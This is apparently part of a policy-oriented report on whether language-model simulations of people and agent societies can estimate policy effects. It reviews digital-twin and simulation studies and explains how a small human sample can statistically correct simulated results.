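A simulation can get the average effect of a policy right without showing which people respond to it. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, point out that randomly reassigning simulated answers among the people in a study could leave the averages and the treatment effect unchanged. With answers shuffled this way, the ministry would still learn how many workers the grant would sway, but not which ones.

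### The simulation of 1,052 people

The figure officials are most likely to have heard about simulated people is "85 per cent". Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) reported it in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They recruited 1,052 Americans, selected to represent the population, and an AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their life and views. To simulate a person, the program put the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into the prompt and told the language model to imitate that person.

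The participants and their agents then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes and behaviour. They also took a personality test, played five economic games and took part in five experiments. The participants repeated all of this two weeks later, because people do not always give the same answer twice.

The agents picked the participant's answer to 68.85 per cent of the survey questions, compared with 27 per cent for random guessing. Participants repeated their own answers 81.25 per cent of the time when asked again two weeks later. The 85 per cent figure is the agents' rate divided by the participants' rate, so it measures accuracy relative to people's own consistency on one survey. Agents that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71 per cent on this adjusted scale, so the interview added 14 points.

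The 85 per cent figure reached policy makers through *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The brief correctly explains what the figure refers to and warns that such agents are not yet reliable. However, the uses it suggests include learning how people would react to health messages or economic shocks. These reactions are treatment effects, and a score for matching survey answers does not show whether agents can predict them.

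Results were weaker in the economic games, in which participants played for real money and decided how to divide it or whether to trust another player. After the same kind of adjustment for consistency, the agents' choices correlated with the participants' at 0.66, compared with 0.80 for personality. Agents given the interviews did not have significantly lower error than agents given only demographic facts. This is discouraging for policy use because the games came closest to measuring what people do rather than what they say.

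Four of the five experiments produced an effect among the human participants, and the same four produced one among the agents. The human and simulated effect sizes correlated at 0.98. But a correlation measures whether larger human effects go with larger simulated ones, not whether the sizes match. In one experiment the effect was 0.33 standard deviations among people and 2.97 among agents, nine times as large. The correlation also depended heavily on one experiment with a reported human effect of 9.45 standard deviations. Across the other four, it was about 0.75.

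Park and colleagues have since revised and retitled the study, using a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The largest human effect the new version reports is 0.90. Agents that receive both the interview and a person's other survey answers now match about 73 per cent of the answers, against about 80 per cent for the participants themselves. But they exaggerate the experimental effects by a median factor of 4.9, and agents with only demographic facts do so by a factor of 8.2. The sample an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a researcher who planned around an effect exaggerated fivefold would recruit about one twenty-fifth of the people required. In the games, none of the prompted agents predicted choices better than assigning everybody the average choice.

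### Digital twins and unfamiliar questions

Researchers now call a simulated copy of a particular person a digital twin. The most widely used public dataset for building them, Twin-2K-500, contains about 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the first test, the twins were 71.7 per cent accurate, which is about 88 per cent of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers, and reproduced roughly half of the experimental effects.

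Peng and colleagues, whose team included a creator of the dataset, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, all registered in advance. To score accuracy, they divided the average distance between a person's answers and their twin's by the length of the answer scale, then subtracted the result from one. They also gave the model less information to see how much the 500 answers contributed.

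| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| The question only | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The twins' answers were 75 per cent accurate, compared with 63 per cent for random answers. The personal data helped the twins tell people apart, but only weakly. The twins' average answer was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the human average. Peng and colleagues calculate that the average answer of ten randomly chosen people would be about as accurate. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

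Some of the errors are biased in directions that matter for AI policy. Compared with their human counterparts, the twins rated algorithmic hiring as more acceptable and online ad targeting as less intrusive. They also gave answers more favorable to government regulation of fees and surcharges. A ministry that used these twins to test a law on AI in recruitment would therefore probably underestimate public unease about the technology.

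People tend to stay with whichever option is preselected. The twins showed this default effect strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the classic experiment was in the model's training data. New AI policies are more like the newly designed experiment than the classic one.

Peng and colleagues also found low correlations with models other than GPT-4.1, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The best from any setup was 0.23. The revised Park study is more encouraging. The answers of Peng's twins were closer to the generic answers of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own. Park's agents, when they had both interview and survey data, matched the person's answers more often (73 per cent) than they matched the generic ones (64 per cent). The questions may explain part of the difference. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews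 contain the answer to about one survey item in ten and a basis for inferring it in about four more. Such interviews would be much less help in predicting answers about an AI law that nobody has heard of.

Wang and colleagues recreated 12 behavioural studies using simulated twins of real people, built from the Twin-2K-500 dataset. They added a study of how Democrats and Republicans see each other, where knowing a person's party should make prediction easier. The twins could reproduce average effects but did little to predict which individuals departed from them. Newer models and richer personal data did not reliably fix this. The problem limits how many human participants such twins can replace, which is a question for statistical calibration.

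### Realistic answers, wrong effects

None of this directly shows whether more realistic simulations also give better estimates of treatment effects. Developers usually assume they do, because they can measure realism with existing surveys but would need an experiment to measure a treatment effect. Li and Ji (2026) tested this assumption in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* by measuring both realism and the accuracy of the effect estimates on the same simulated answers.

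Li and Ji had three language models simulate every participant in an international experiment, in which 59,508 people in 62 countries had received one of 11 climate interventions or none. In one intervention, for example, people learned how many scientists agree about climate change, and in another they wrote a letter to future generations. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, which meant completing a task to have trees planted. Each prompt described the person's demographics, possessions, politics and view of the scientific consensus. Prompts for treated participants also included the text of the intervention.

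For comparison, Li and Ji used two ordinary regression methods with the same background facts. On a scale of 0 to 100, the language models missed individual answers by 24.3 to 26.1 points on average, and the regressions by 23.0 and 23.7, so the mean errors were nearly equal, with a ratio of 1.07. On treatment effects, the language models were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points and the regressions by 4.3 to 4.4, a ratio of 2.10.

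Li and Ji fitted the regressions separately for each condition, on 80 per cent of the data, so the regressions were trained on people who had received the intervention. An official considering a new policy would have no such data, and the 2.10 therefore doesn't mean that a ministry could have halved its error by switching to regression. The important finding is that the near-tie on realism did not indicate the gap in the effects.

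In a second test, Li and Ji compared several prompts as a careful developer would, using participants from the control group, for whom only realism can be measured. The prompt with the lowest individual error for all three models showed the model the real answers of six similar people from the same country. But it made the treatment-effect estimates worse in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the effect on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points, even though the six examples for a treated participant came from people who had received the same intervention. Another prompt, which had the model reason from values to beliefs to behaviour, improved the effect estimates in 8 of the 9 combinations, but a developer who selected by realism would not have consistently chosen it.

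How realistically a country was simulated also barely predicted how accurate the simulated effects were there. Across countries, the rank correlation between the two kinds of error was 0.10. For GPT-4o-mini, only three of the ten most realistically simulated countries were also among the ten with the most accurate effects.

Li and Ji trace part of the problem to simulated people acting on their attitudes far more than real people do. Among real participants, belief in climate change hardly predicted how many trees they had planted (a correlation of 0.11). In GPT-4o-mini's answers, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the values prompt, even though the questions about belief and action were put to the model separately. Reversing an intervention's argument to oppose climate action generally lowered its simulated effect on attitudes but did not consistently change its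 simulated effect on action.

The tight link can't be the whole explanation, because the values prompt had the tightest link and the best effect estimates. Telling the model that behaviour changes less than attitudes do reduced the error in action for one intervention, barely changed it for another and raised it by 8 points for a third. Still, an evaluator has good reason to trust simulated behaviour less than simulated opinion. In the retraining example, agents who say that AI worries them may enrol in large numbers, while real workers with the same worries put off enrolling.

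Two further climate experiments, with 20,785 participants, likewise showed no consistent relationship between realism and accurate effects. The study's main weakness is that it used small, cheap models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), all of which were old by 2026. The ratio of 2.10 therefore can't be assumed to hold for a current frontier model, and the gap between attitude and action may differ on other topics. The warning against relying on realism depends much less on the model, because it follows from the arithmetic of differences. Park and colleagues' results with Claude Opus 5.5 also suggest that exaggerated effects are not confined to small models.

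### Simulated respondents who ranked the effects well

The most favourable evidence for simulated respondents comes from a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments with nationally representative American samples, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They prompted GPT-4 to respond as people with various demographic profiles, giving it the same material and questions as the real participants. They then compared the simulated answers across conditions to estimate the treatment effects.

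The simulated and real effects correlated strongly. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) gives the correlation as 0.85 in the 2024 version of the work, about as good as pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that were still unpublished when the model's training data ended, so memorization cannot explain it. It was lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to that of pooled experts. The 2024 version also had low correlations for field experiments and for differences in effect between demographic groups.

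The simulated effects were also about twice as large as the real ones, as the economist Steve Bickley stresses in a commentary. This explains much of the apparent conflict with Li and Ji, who measured how far off the estimates were, whereas Ashokkumar and colleagues mainly tested whether the model could rank effects. If a simulation doubles every effect, its estimates correlate perfectly with the real effects, but each estimate is off by the size of the real effect, the same error as predicting no effect every time.

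A simulation of this kind could save a ministry money when it needs only a ranking of options, for example to choose which of six letters about the retraining grant to test on real workers. To decide whether the grant is worth its cost, the ministry needs to know the size of the grant's effect. Halving the simulated effect would not reliably correct the exaggeration, which varied from 1.3-fold to 9-fold across the five experiments in the original Park study.

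### Asking for the effect directly

A much simpler way to get a number from a language model is to ask for it directly. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the registered plans of economic studies and asked them to forecast the effects. A typical question was by how many percentage points a set of prices would change the probability that a shop visitor buys something.

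The models forecast results that first became public in 2026, after the models' training data ended. Nearly all came from randomised trials. The most recent model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers released from May onwards. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for Vivalt's benchmark, which predicts that each paper will find the average effect of the others. Mean errors were larger, at 0.098 for the model and 0.122 for the benchmark, because the model's forecasts were far off for a few papers.

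For example, if half the people in a group have a job, the standard deviation of employment is 50 percentage points, so an error of 0.053 standard deviations is about 2.7 points. That accuracy is impressive for a forecast made from a study plan alone, but an effect of 3 points would be a good result for many labour programmes, so an error of this size can still determine whether a programme looks worthwhile.

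The obvious concern is that the models may have already seen the results. They had no web access, and Vivalt excluded papers if a search showed that their findings had been disclosed earlier, for instance in a talk or an abstract. Vivalt also asked the models to report any results they remembered. They reported none for the papers in the sample but did recognise some from papers that had already been excluded, which suggests that asking can reveal remembered results. Vivalt also removed the best-forecast papers one by one, up to about half the sample, and the models still beat the benchmark on the rest.

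The models also estimated their uncertainty fairly well. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80 per cent of the time. The ranges from five of the six models contained it 75 to 83 per cent of the time, and those from the oldest, GPT-5.1, contained it 65 per cent of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges generally had larger errors, so an official can tell to some extent which forecasts to distrust.

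The benchmark uses no information about the intervention, so an expert in the field might well beat it. The sample also favours studies that are easy to forecast. Only 1,459 of the 14,103 questions that could be put to the models remained after matching with published results and later checks, and the papers had unusually detailed plans. An earlier attempt, *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025), found weaknesses in predictions about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Trials on these subjects could lower the average if they made up more of the sample.

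### The forecast as a rival to the simulation

Vivalt tested language models as forecasters, which is a different task from simulating a society, though a company selling an agent society might cite the study as proof that language models can predict what policies do. A forecasting model can draw on its training data about similar trials, including the fact that most effects are small. In an agent society, the estimated effect depends on thousands of separate replies and the program's rules. A model may correctly forecast that grants of this kind raise enrolment by about 3 points and still write an eager acceptance for almost every simulated worker. *Bias Cascade* described this gap between a model's forecasts and the behaviour of the agents it simulates.

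The results so far fit this account. GPT-6 Astra's direct forecasts were close to the reported effects, while Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the same year, exaggerated effects about fivefold when it role-played people. The studies differ in too many other ways to support a firm conclusion, and one of them covers only five experiments.

The task at which Ashokkumar and colleagues succeeded is closer to what an agent society does, since their model played individual people. But those people read a text and answered alone. They did not lose income, watch what others did or change their minds over several weeks. Whether agents do these things as people do, in repeated games and other group settings, needs a separate test.

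The forecasts also share a limit with the trials, which don't measure what happens when a policy applies to everyone. A trial compares people who received a grant with others in the same economy who did not. If every displaced worker gets the grant, the retrained workers compete for the same vacancies, and employment may rise much less than one would predict from the trial. Capturing this kind of feedback is the best reason to simulate a society, but accurate forecasts of trials cannot show that a simulation gets it right.

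Direct forecasts are the natural comparison for an agent society, because they take only a few prompts and have a record that others can check. An evaluator can ask the team to get a forecast from the same model, using the same policy description, before running the simulation. Both methods should then predict the outcomes of a set of policies or trials whose results came out after the model was trained. The evaluator compares their errors with each other and with those of a simple guess that nothing will change. If the society does no better than the forecast, the official has no reason to prefer its estimate, though its transcripts may still provide ideas. The team could also give the transcripts to the forecasting model. If its forecasts do not improve, the simulation has probably added little to the information already in the model.

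Defenders of simulation can object that the most important AI policies have no precedent. Vivalt's trials were of ordinary size, and the sudden displacement of a tenth of a country's clerical workers would be far outside that experience. This is a good reason to trust the forecast less but hardly a reason to trust the simulation more, because the agents' replies come from a model trained on the same kind of text, which contains no such event either. A forecast can at least give a wider range when the outcome is more uncertain, while thirty runs of a simulation may agree closely and all be wrong.

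The forecast to beat can combine a language model's predictions with human forecasts. In Ashokkumar and colleagues' experiments, the combination was more accurate than either alone, so a ministry that employs a few labour economists can set a stronger baseline at almost no cost.

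## Correcting simulated results with a small human sample

An official who compares simulated people with real ones will usually find errors. The developer will usually offer to fix them by rewriting the personas, adding interviews or fine-tuning the model (training it further on real people's answers). The official could instead leave the model unchanged, measure its errors on a small sample of real people and subtract them from the result. Hullman, Broska and colleagues argue in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) that these two approaches support different kinds of claims.

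### Heuristic repair and statistical calibration

In heuristic repair, a team improves the simulation until its answers resemble human answers in one study. The team then uses simulated answers as if they were human in a related study that has no human answers. It cannot measure the model's error in the second study, so it relies on the two studies being alike. Statistical calibration combines simulated data with a human sample from the same study, so the team can estimate the model's error and correct for it.

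A match with human results can be weak evidence even in the first study. Suppose a team accepts a simulated effect if it is within five points of the human one, and a retraining grant changed real workers' outcomes by one point. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) points out that a reference that ignores the treatment and always reports zero would pass this test, provided the human estimate is precise enough. Counting significant results can also mislead. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects, but also found significant effects in up to 83 per cent of the cases where the human result was not significant. The rates varied by model, but if a single model had both, its significant results would be no evidence that the human results were significant.

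A more accurate model does not necessarily solve this, because small errors greatly distort the results when they are related to the thing under study. In a test by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90 per cent accurate gave a regression estimate that was off by about 30 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time. *Large Language Models* (2024), which sets out an econometric framework for such uses, concludes that simulated subjects can replace people only if they reproduce human behaviour in the researcher's own experiment without measurement error. To show that they do, a team would already need the human data from that experiment.

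Heuristic repair is still good enough for exploration, such as finding a confusing question before a survey goes out, because a bad suggestion wastes only part of the budget as long as the final test uses human participants. Confirmatory research, which tests a specific hypothesis, needs an estimate with a known margin of error, which calibration can provide. A claim about the size of a policy's effect is confirmatory, even if the team built the simulation for exploration.

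### How the correction works

Suppose a ministry wants to know how many displaced workers would say yes to retraining if it offered them a grant. It asks 500 workers, chosen at random from a register, and 23 per cent say yes. The language model answers the same question as each of those 500 people, using their register entries, and says yes for 41 per cent. It also answers for 10,000 other workers on the register, and says yes for 40 per cent. The basic estimator is

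corrected mean = mean simulated answer in the large group + mean of (human answer − simulated answer) in the paired sample

which gives 40 + (23 − 41), or 22 per cent.

The model's bias cancels out on average because it enters the two terms with opposite signs. If the model overstates enrolment by 18 points, the first term is 18 points too high and the second is, on average, 18 points too low. The ministry doesn't need to know why the model errs. The gap among 500 people can still differ by chance from the gap in the whole register, and the margin of error has to allow for that.

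The cancellation depends on some conditions that a report should document:

- The 500 people are a random sample of the population that the 10,000 represent, or the team knows each person's chance of selection and can reweight. If mostly optimistic workers reply, the correction fits optimistic workers.
- People and model answer the same question under the same condition, and the model, prompt and settings are the same for both groups. A team that improves the prompt halfway through must rerun the paired sample.
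- The team has not used the 500 answers to build or fine-tune the model. Otherwise the gap will look smaller among those 500 than it is among everyone else.

The correction also applies only to what the team measured in people. If the 500 workers said whether they would enrol, the corrected figure is an estimate of how many workers would say yes, and many of those may never enrol.

### What 500 people are worth

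The correction removes bias whether the model is good or bad, but the model's quality determines how much precision the ministry gains. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the formulas. Let n be the number of people, N the number of simulated answers in the large group, σ_Y² the variance of human answers, σ_f² the variance of simulated answers, and ρ the correlation between a person's answer and the model's answer for that person. Then

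variance with people only = σ_Y² / n

variance of the basic estimator = σ_f² / N + (σ_Y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_Yσ_f) / n

If both variances are 1 and simulated answers are unlimited, the second formula reduces to 2(1 − ρ)/n, which is smaller than 1/n only if ρ is above 0.5. Below 0.5, subtracting the model's answers adds more noise than it removes, and the ministry would do better to ignore the simulation.

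Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by giving the simulated answers a weight, λ:

weighted estimate = mean human answer + λ × (mean simulated answer in the large group − mean simulated answer in the paired sample)

A weight of 1 gives the basic estimator and a weight of 0 gives the human average alone. With unlimited simulated answers, the best weight is ρσ_Y/σ_f, and the variance falls to σ_Y²(1 − ρ²)/n. Dividing 500 by 2(1 − ρ) or by 1 − ρ² shows how many people a purely human survey would need for the same precision:

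| Correlation | Basic estimator | Weighted estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 people | 500 people |
| 0.2 | 313 people | 521 people |
| 0.6 | 625 people | 781 people |
| 0.9 | 2,500 people | 2,632 people |

Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.2 for their digital twins. At that correlation, an unlimited supply of simulated people adds the equivalent of 21 real ones. A finite supply adds less. At a correlation of 0.6, using 5,000 simulated answers instead of an unlimited number reduces the equivalent sample from 781 real people to 743.

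The correlation in these formulas is across individuals, so a model can get the average exactly right without making the estimate more precise. A small sample is imprecise because the people in it may differ from the average by chance, and a model that gives the same answer for everybody provides no information about those differences. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) likewise finds that the variance depends on how hard the model's errors are to correct, not on its accuracy as such. Developers' claims of accurate averages therefore don't show how much a model would improve an estimate from a small sample.

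Without a human sample, adding simulated answers makes the results more misleading, because it shrinks the apparent margin of error without reducing the bias. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) calls this false precision and proposes limiting the number of simulated answers based on how well the model has matched human data.

To estimate a treatment effect, the team needs real people both with and without the policy. It corrects each group separately and subtracts one mean from the other, so the variances of the two means add. With 250 people in each group and unit variances, the 95 per cent margin of error using the human answers alone is 0.175 standard deviations. Adding weighted simulated answers reduces it to 0.172 if their correlation with the human answers is 0.2, and to 0.140 if it is 0.6. If half the workers would otherwise have a job, 0.140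 is 7 percentage points. That is more than many labour programmes achieve, so a valid corrected simulation of this size could still fail to detect the effect of a worthwhile grant.

*Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes software for planning experiments that combine human answers with model predictions. Its example has a budget of $5,000, with human answers at $5 each and predictions at one cent each. The predictions, made up for the example, correlate well with the human answers, at roughly 0.6 to 0.8, but the recommended design still spends 97 per cent of the budget on human answers.

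### Gains on real data

In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tried the correction on three questions from American surveys, about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. They used four small language models and 100 human answers per question. Uncorrected, the simulated averages were off by 35 to 86 per cent, depending on how the team prompted or fine-tuned the models. The weighted correction reduced the error to between 3 and 5 per cent.

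The gain in precision was much smaller. With the basic estimator, the 100 people gave only as much precision as 57 to 68 people would have given alone, as the formula predicts for weak correlations. The weighted estimator added the equivalent of 1 to 7 people on average and 14 in the best case. Its weights averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, so it removed the model's bias largely by giving the model little influence. Stronger models might do better, but the earlier evidence on digital twins gives little reason to expect a large improvement. In a larger study that Hullman and colleagues describe, Broska, Howes and van Loon combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, which gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions.

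Krsteski and colleagues also divided 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning and correction. The error was lowest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction, so a team can combine the two, but most of the human data should go to correction. A correct overall average can hide worse errors in some groups. When they shifted all the simulated diets by the overall correction, the error fell in six of the seven groups they report but rose from 4.6 to 7.3 per cent among women. A ministry that particularly cares about older clerical workers therefore needs enough of them in its human sample.

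Another problem with small samples is that the team has to estimate the best weight from the same few people. *No Free Lunch* (2025) proves that, in a simple version of the method, the usual variance formula then always makes the weighted estimate look more precise than the human average, even when it isn't. Van Loon and Kanopka recommend choosing the weight on one part of the sample and applying it to the other.

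### Policies that nobody has tried

The main obstacle to correcting a simulation of a proposed policy is that nobody has lived under the policy yet. One of the invented simulations in the previous section matched real workers without the grant but predicted three times the grant's real effect. A human sample taken before the grant exists would show no gap between the simulation and real workers, so the correction would be zero and the exaggeration would remain. The ministry can ask people to imagine the grant, but it would then be correcting the simulation towards what they imagine they would do.

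Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, reach the same conclusion for companies that test products on simulated users. They find that these companies cannot in general verify the effects of a new intervention without outcome data from people, and that the assumptions needed to do without such data are hardest to justify where simulation could be most useful.

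The problem is worse when the outcome belongs to a whole society. Suppose a team wants to know how a law on replacing staff with AI affects national unemployment. The team can run the simulated country ten thousand times, but the real country has only one unemployment rate. Surveying more of its workers does not help, because they all share one labour market and one law. If the team applied the basic estimator after the law came in, it would take the simulated average and add the difference between the real rate and that average. The simulated average would cancel out, leaving only the real rate. The team would also have no second country from which to judge how much such differences vary, and no record of the same country without the law.

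*LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh, 2026) shows how a calibrated society can look stronger than it is. The team, from the consultancy PwC, used ten personas to simulate how people in the United Arab Emirates changed their movements under COVID-19 restrictions, and fitted the output to a year of Google mobility data. On ten later dates, the calibrated simulation had an average error of 25.8, compared with 32.5 for a standard machine-learning forecast and 78.3 for the simulation without calibration. But the calibrated simulation beat the forecast in only three of the six categories of movement, and its overall lead came entirely from workplaces. Across the other five categories, its average error was 29.4, compared with 24.9 for the forecast.

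A year of daily data also provides less evidence than it seems to, because restrictions, infections and habits changed together in one country. The fit therefore cannot separate the effect of the restrictions from everything else. Koaik and colleagues accept this and say their simulated alternatives, such as looser restrictions on a given day, show plausible behaviour rather than causal effects.

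### Partial remedies

A pilot is the most direct way to get the missing outcomes. The ministry gives the grant to some workers at random, records what they and a comparison group do, and uses both groups to correct the simulation. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) shows that predictions can make such a trial more precise even when they are biased. Persson and colleagues propose choosing the size of the pilot, n, to minimise

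expected loss = n × c + N × ℓ × P(error in the estimated effect > κ)

where c is the cost per participant, N the number of people the policy will cover, ℓ the loss per person from a wrong decision, and κ the largest error that would not matter. The more harm a mistake would do and the less the policy resembles earlier ones, the larger the pilot should be. A large enough pilot is an ordinary experiment, and the simulation is then hardly needed.

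A pilot that gives the grant to scattered individuals misses the effects that appear only when everybody receives it. A pilot that covers whole towns can capture some of these effects, but then each town counts as one observation. If simulated and real outcomes had a correlation of 0.6 across towns, adding the simulation could make twenty towns as informative as about 31, but twenty towns may be too few to estimate how much weight the simulation should get. For a rule that applies only to the few companies that train the most advanced AI models, there are almost no companies on which to run a pilot.

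Governments often create something like a pilot by accident when regions adopt a policy at different times. A team can simulate every region, check the simulated differences between early adopters and regions still waiting against the actual ones, and use the errors to correct the simulation for the rest. This fails if regions adopted early because they expected unusual results, or if the policy's effects spilled across borders. Regions may also differ too much for the correction to carry over. *Design of policy digital twins incorporating multi-level agent based modelling* (2026) warns that a model that fits one city cannot be assumed to fit another and has to be validated in several. The tracker that Koaik and colleagues used for the Emirates records restrictions in more than 180 countries, so their framework could be tested much more rigorously than it was. Staggered adoption helps later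 regions most, since the first region has to decide before any of this evidence exists.

Similar past policies can supply paired simulated and human outcomes before anyone adopts the new policy. Persson and colleagues describe how a team could use old experiments to learn how simulated answers relate to human ones, then apply that relation to a new intervention. This requires two assumptions: the simulated answer, together with the person's known characteristics, captures every way the policy changes the human outcome, and the relation is the same in the new case. The first assumption fails if, for example, a grant works partly because a caseworker telephones people who miss a class, and the simulation has no caseworkers. Old data can refute these assumptions but cannot confirm them for a new kind of policy.

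Persson and colleagues applied calibration to 417 headline experiments from the website Upworthy. Phrasing a headline as a question lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points, and the model's raw predictions gave 39 per cent of that effect. The two best calibration methods raised this to 62 and 68 per cent. Persson and colleagues write that this closes the gap, because the remaining difference was within sampling error. An official would still have underestimated the effect by about a third, even though the old and new cases came from the same website. Because the role-played survey respondents described earlier exaggerated effects instead, no standard discount can replace the paired data.

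Finally, a team can calibrate only the individual decisions and use the simulation to estimate their consequences. For example, it might put 500 real workers in the situation that the agents face in the first round, use their choices to correct the simulated enrolment rate, and make the agents enrol at the corrected rate. This is often feasible for a new policy, at least with hypothetical choices, and it replaces the assumption that is easiest to check. It doesn't cover situations that arise only later in a run, such as a town where half the employers have closed, unless the team also puts those situations to people. Inferring individual decisions from aggregate data instead is difficult, because many different sets of decisions can produce the same total.

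Correct averages for individuals also do not guarantee a correct result for the group. Suppose each of a hundred managers will conceal AI incidents once a certain number of the others do. If that number is 50 for everyone, nobody starts. If it is 0 for one manager, 1 for the next, and so on up to 99, the first manager conceals, the second follows, and eventually all hundred do. The average threshold is 50 in the first group and 49.5 in the second, so researchers who corrected only the average could not tell the groups apart.

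## Comparing simulated groups with real groups

The two groups of managers had almost the same average but ended up at opposite extremes. Repeated interaction can similarly turn a small error in each agent into a large error in the group's result. Suppose several AI companies share the cost of safety research. Each pays half of what it can afford in the first year, then 90 per cent of the previous year's average in each later year. By the tenth year they pay only 19 per cent of what they can afford. Now suppose a simulation is accurate except that its agents match the previous year's average in full. In the second year the agents pay 50 per cent and the real companies 45, a gap that most evaluators would accept. By the tenth year the gap has grown to 31 points, because the agents still pay 50 per cent.

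An evaluator who tested only single decisions would probably pass these agents, because each decision is nearly right given what the others have just paid. Feedback can also reduce errors. The random traders described earlier still produced an efficient market because the market's rules made up for their mistakes. An evaluator therefore can't infer how wrong the group will be from the size of the individual errors.

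A simulated group can also match a real group's overall behaviour even when its individual agents don't behave like people. In the networked prisoner's dilemma that Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues simulated, the chosen model reproduced the early decline of human cooperation and its later levelling off. But people's choices followed different patterns after cooperation and after defection, and the agents did not follow these patterns even approximately. Such a simulation may fit past data well but fail as soon as a policy changes what people respond to. In the earlier example, incident reports could decline by the same amount because competitors stay silent or because the form is long, but the two causes call for different remedies.

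### How published simulations are validated

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 papers that simulated human social behaviour with interacting language-model agents. Of these, 22 relied mainly on subjective judgement as evidence that their simulations were realistic, and 15 offered no other evidence.

In some studies, researchers, paid online workers or another language model rated whether the agents' behaviour was believable. This is a poor test because untrained people struggle to tell AI-written text from human text, and language models tend to favour their own output. Other teams argued that their results resembled a well-known social pattern, such as the formation of echo chambers. This is also weak evidence when the model's training data probably included descriptions of the pattern.

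About half of the papers included some objective comparison with outside evidence, such as Twitter posts or the results of experiments with people. These comparisons often revealed differences that did not appear in the ratings. For example, agents wrote longer and more polite messages than people do. In a simulation of Reddit, early likes and dislikes swayed later agents more than they sway people, and this kind of error grows as agents react to one another.

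Human data help only if they concern the behaviour that the simulation is supposed to explain. Larooij and Törnberg give the example of a simulation that tests how a recommendation algorithm affects a social network. Researchers would need to show that its agents share posts, react to what they see and form connections as real users do. Showing only that the agents write like real users would provide little evidence about the algorithm. They also ask researchers to run simulations several times and, where feasible, to check how sensitive the result is to important settings.

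One person classified the papers, and the search dates from March 2025, so the exact counts matter less than the pattern. The larger and more recent PIMMUR audit also found that most studies lacked a comparison with human data.

Officials may also see scores that look like validation but don't measure how well a simulation matches real groups. *ABSClaw* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns a written request into a working simulation. One of its simulations, of AI automation and job transitions among 1.5 million agents, scored 173 out of 200. Half of the 200 points are for running properly and meeting the specification. A language model awards the other half for faithful implementation, code quality and plausible results. A simulation could therefore score highly and still be wrong about what happens to workers.

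### Five games with known human results

The most direct test so far of whether groups of agents behave like groups of people is SILICA, a benchmark that Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran on 12 open-weight models, that is, models anyone can download. It comprises 9,115 runs of five kinds of game, each with a human anchor:

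- In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two agents play ten rounds. People cooperate in roughly 20 to 50 per cent of rounds, and less as the game goes on.
- In the public goods game, four agents receive 20 points in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a common pot. Every point contributed pays 0.4 points to each of the four, so the contributor loses 0.6 while the group as a whole gains. People start at about half their points and end near 15 per cent. In one version, players can also pay to reduce one another's points as a punishment.
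- The bargaining games include the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, neither gets anything. People offer 40 on average.
- In the 11–20 game, each of two players asks for a number of points between 11 and 20 and receives it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20, so it pays to think one step ahead of the opponent. People most often ask for 17.
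- In the naming game, 24 agents meet in random pairs and try to say the same name. Human groups always settle on one name.

For most of the anchors, Bin Tareaf used an equivalence test: a model matched people only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for its difference from the human figure lay within a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 5 percentage points for ultimatum offers and 10 for public goods contributions. Finding no significant difference was not enough, since a study with few runs would easily produce that result.

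| Outcome | Human anchor | Models that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods, first round | 50% of points contributed | 8 of 11 |
| Public goods, last round | 15% of points contributed | 0 of 11 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in 20–50% of rounds | 0 of 12 |
| Ultimatum game | Offer of 40% | 1 of 12 |
| Dictator game (one player divides the points alone) | 28% given away | 0 of 12 |
| Naming game | A shared name always emerges | 10 of 12, in most or all runs |

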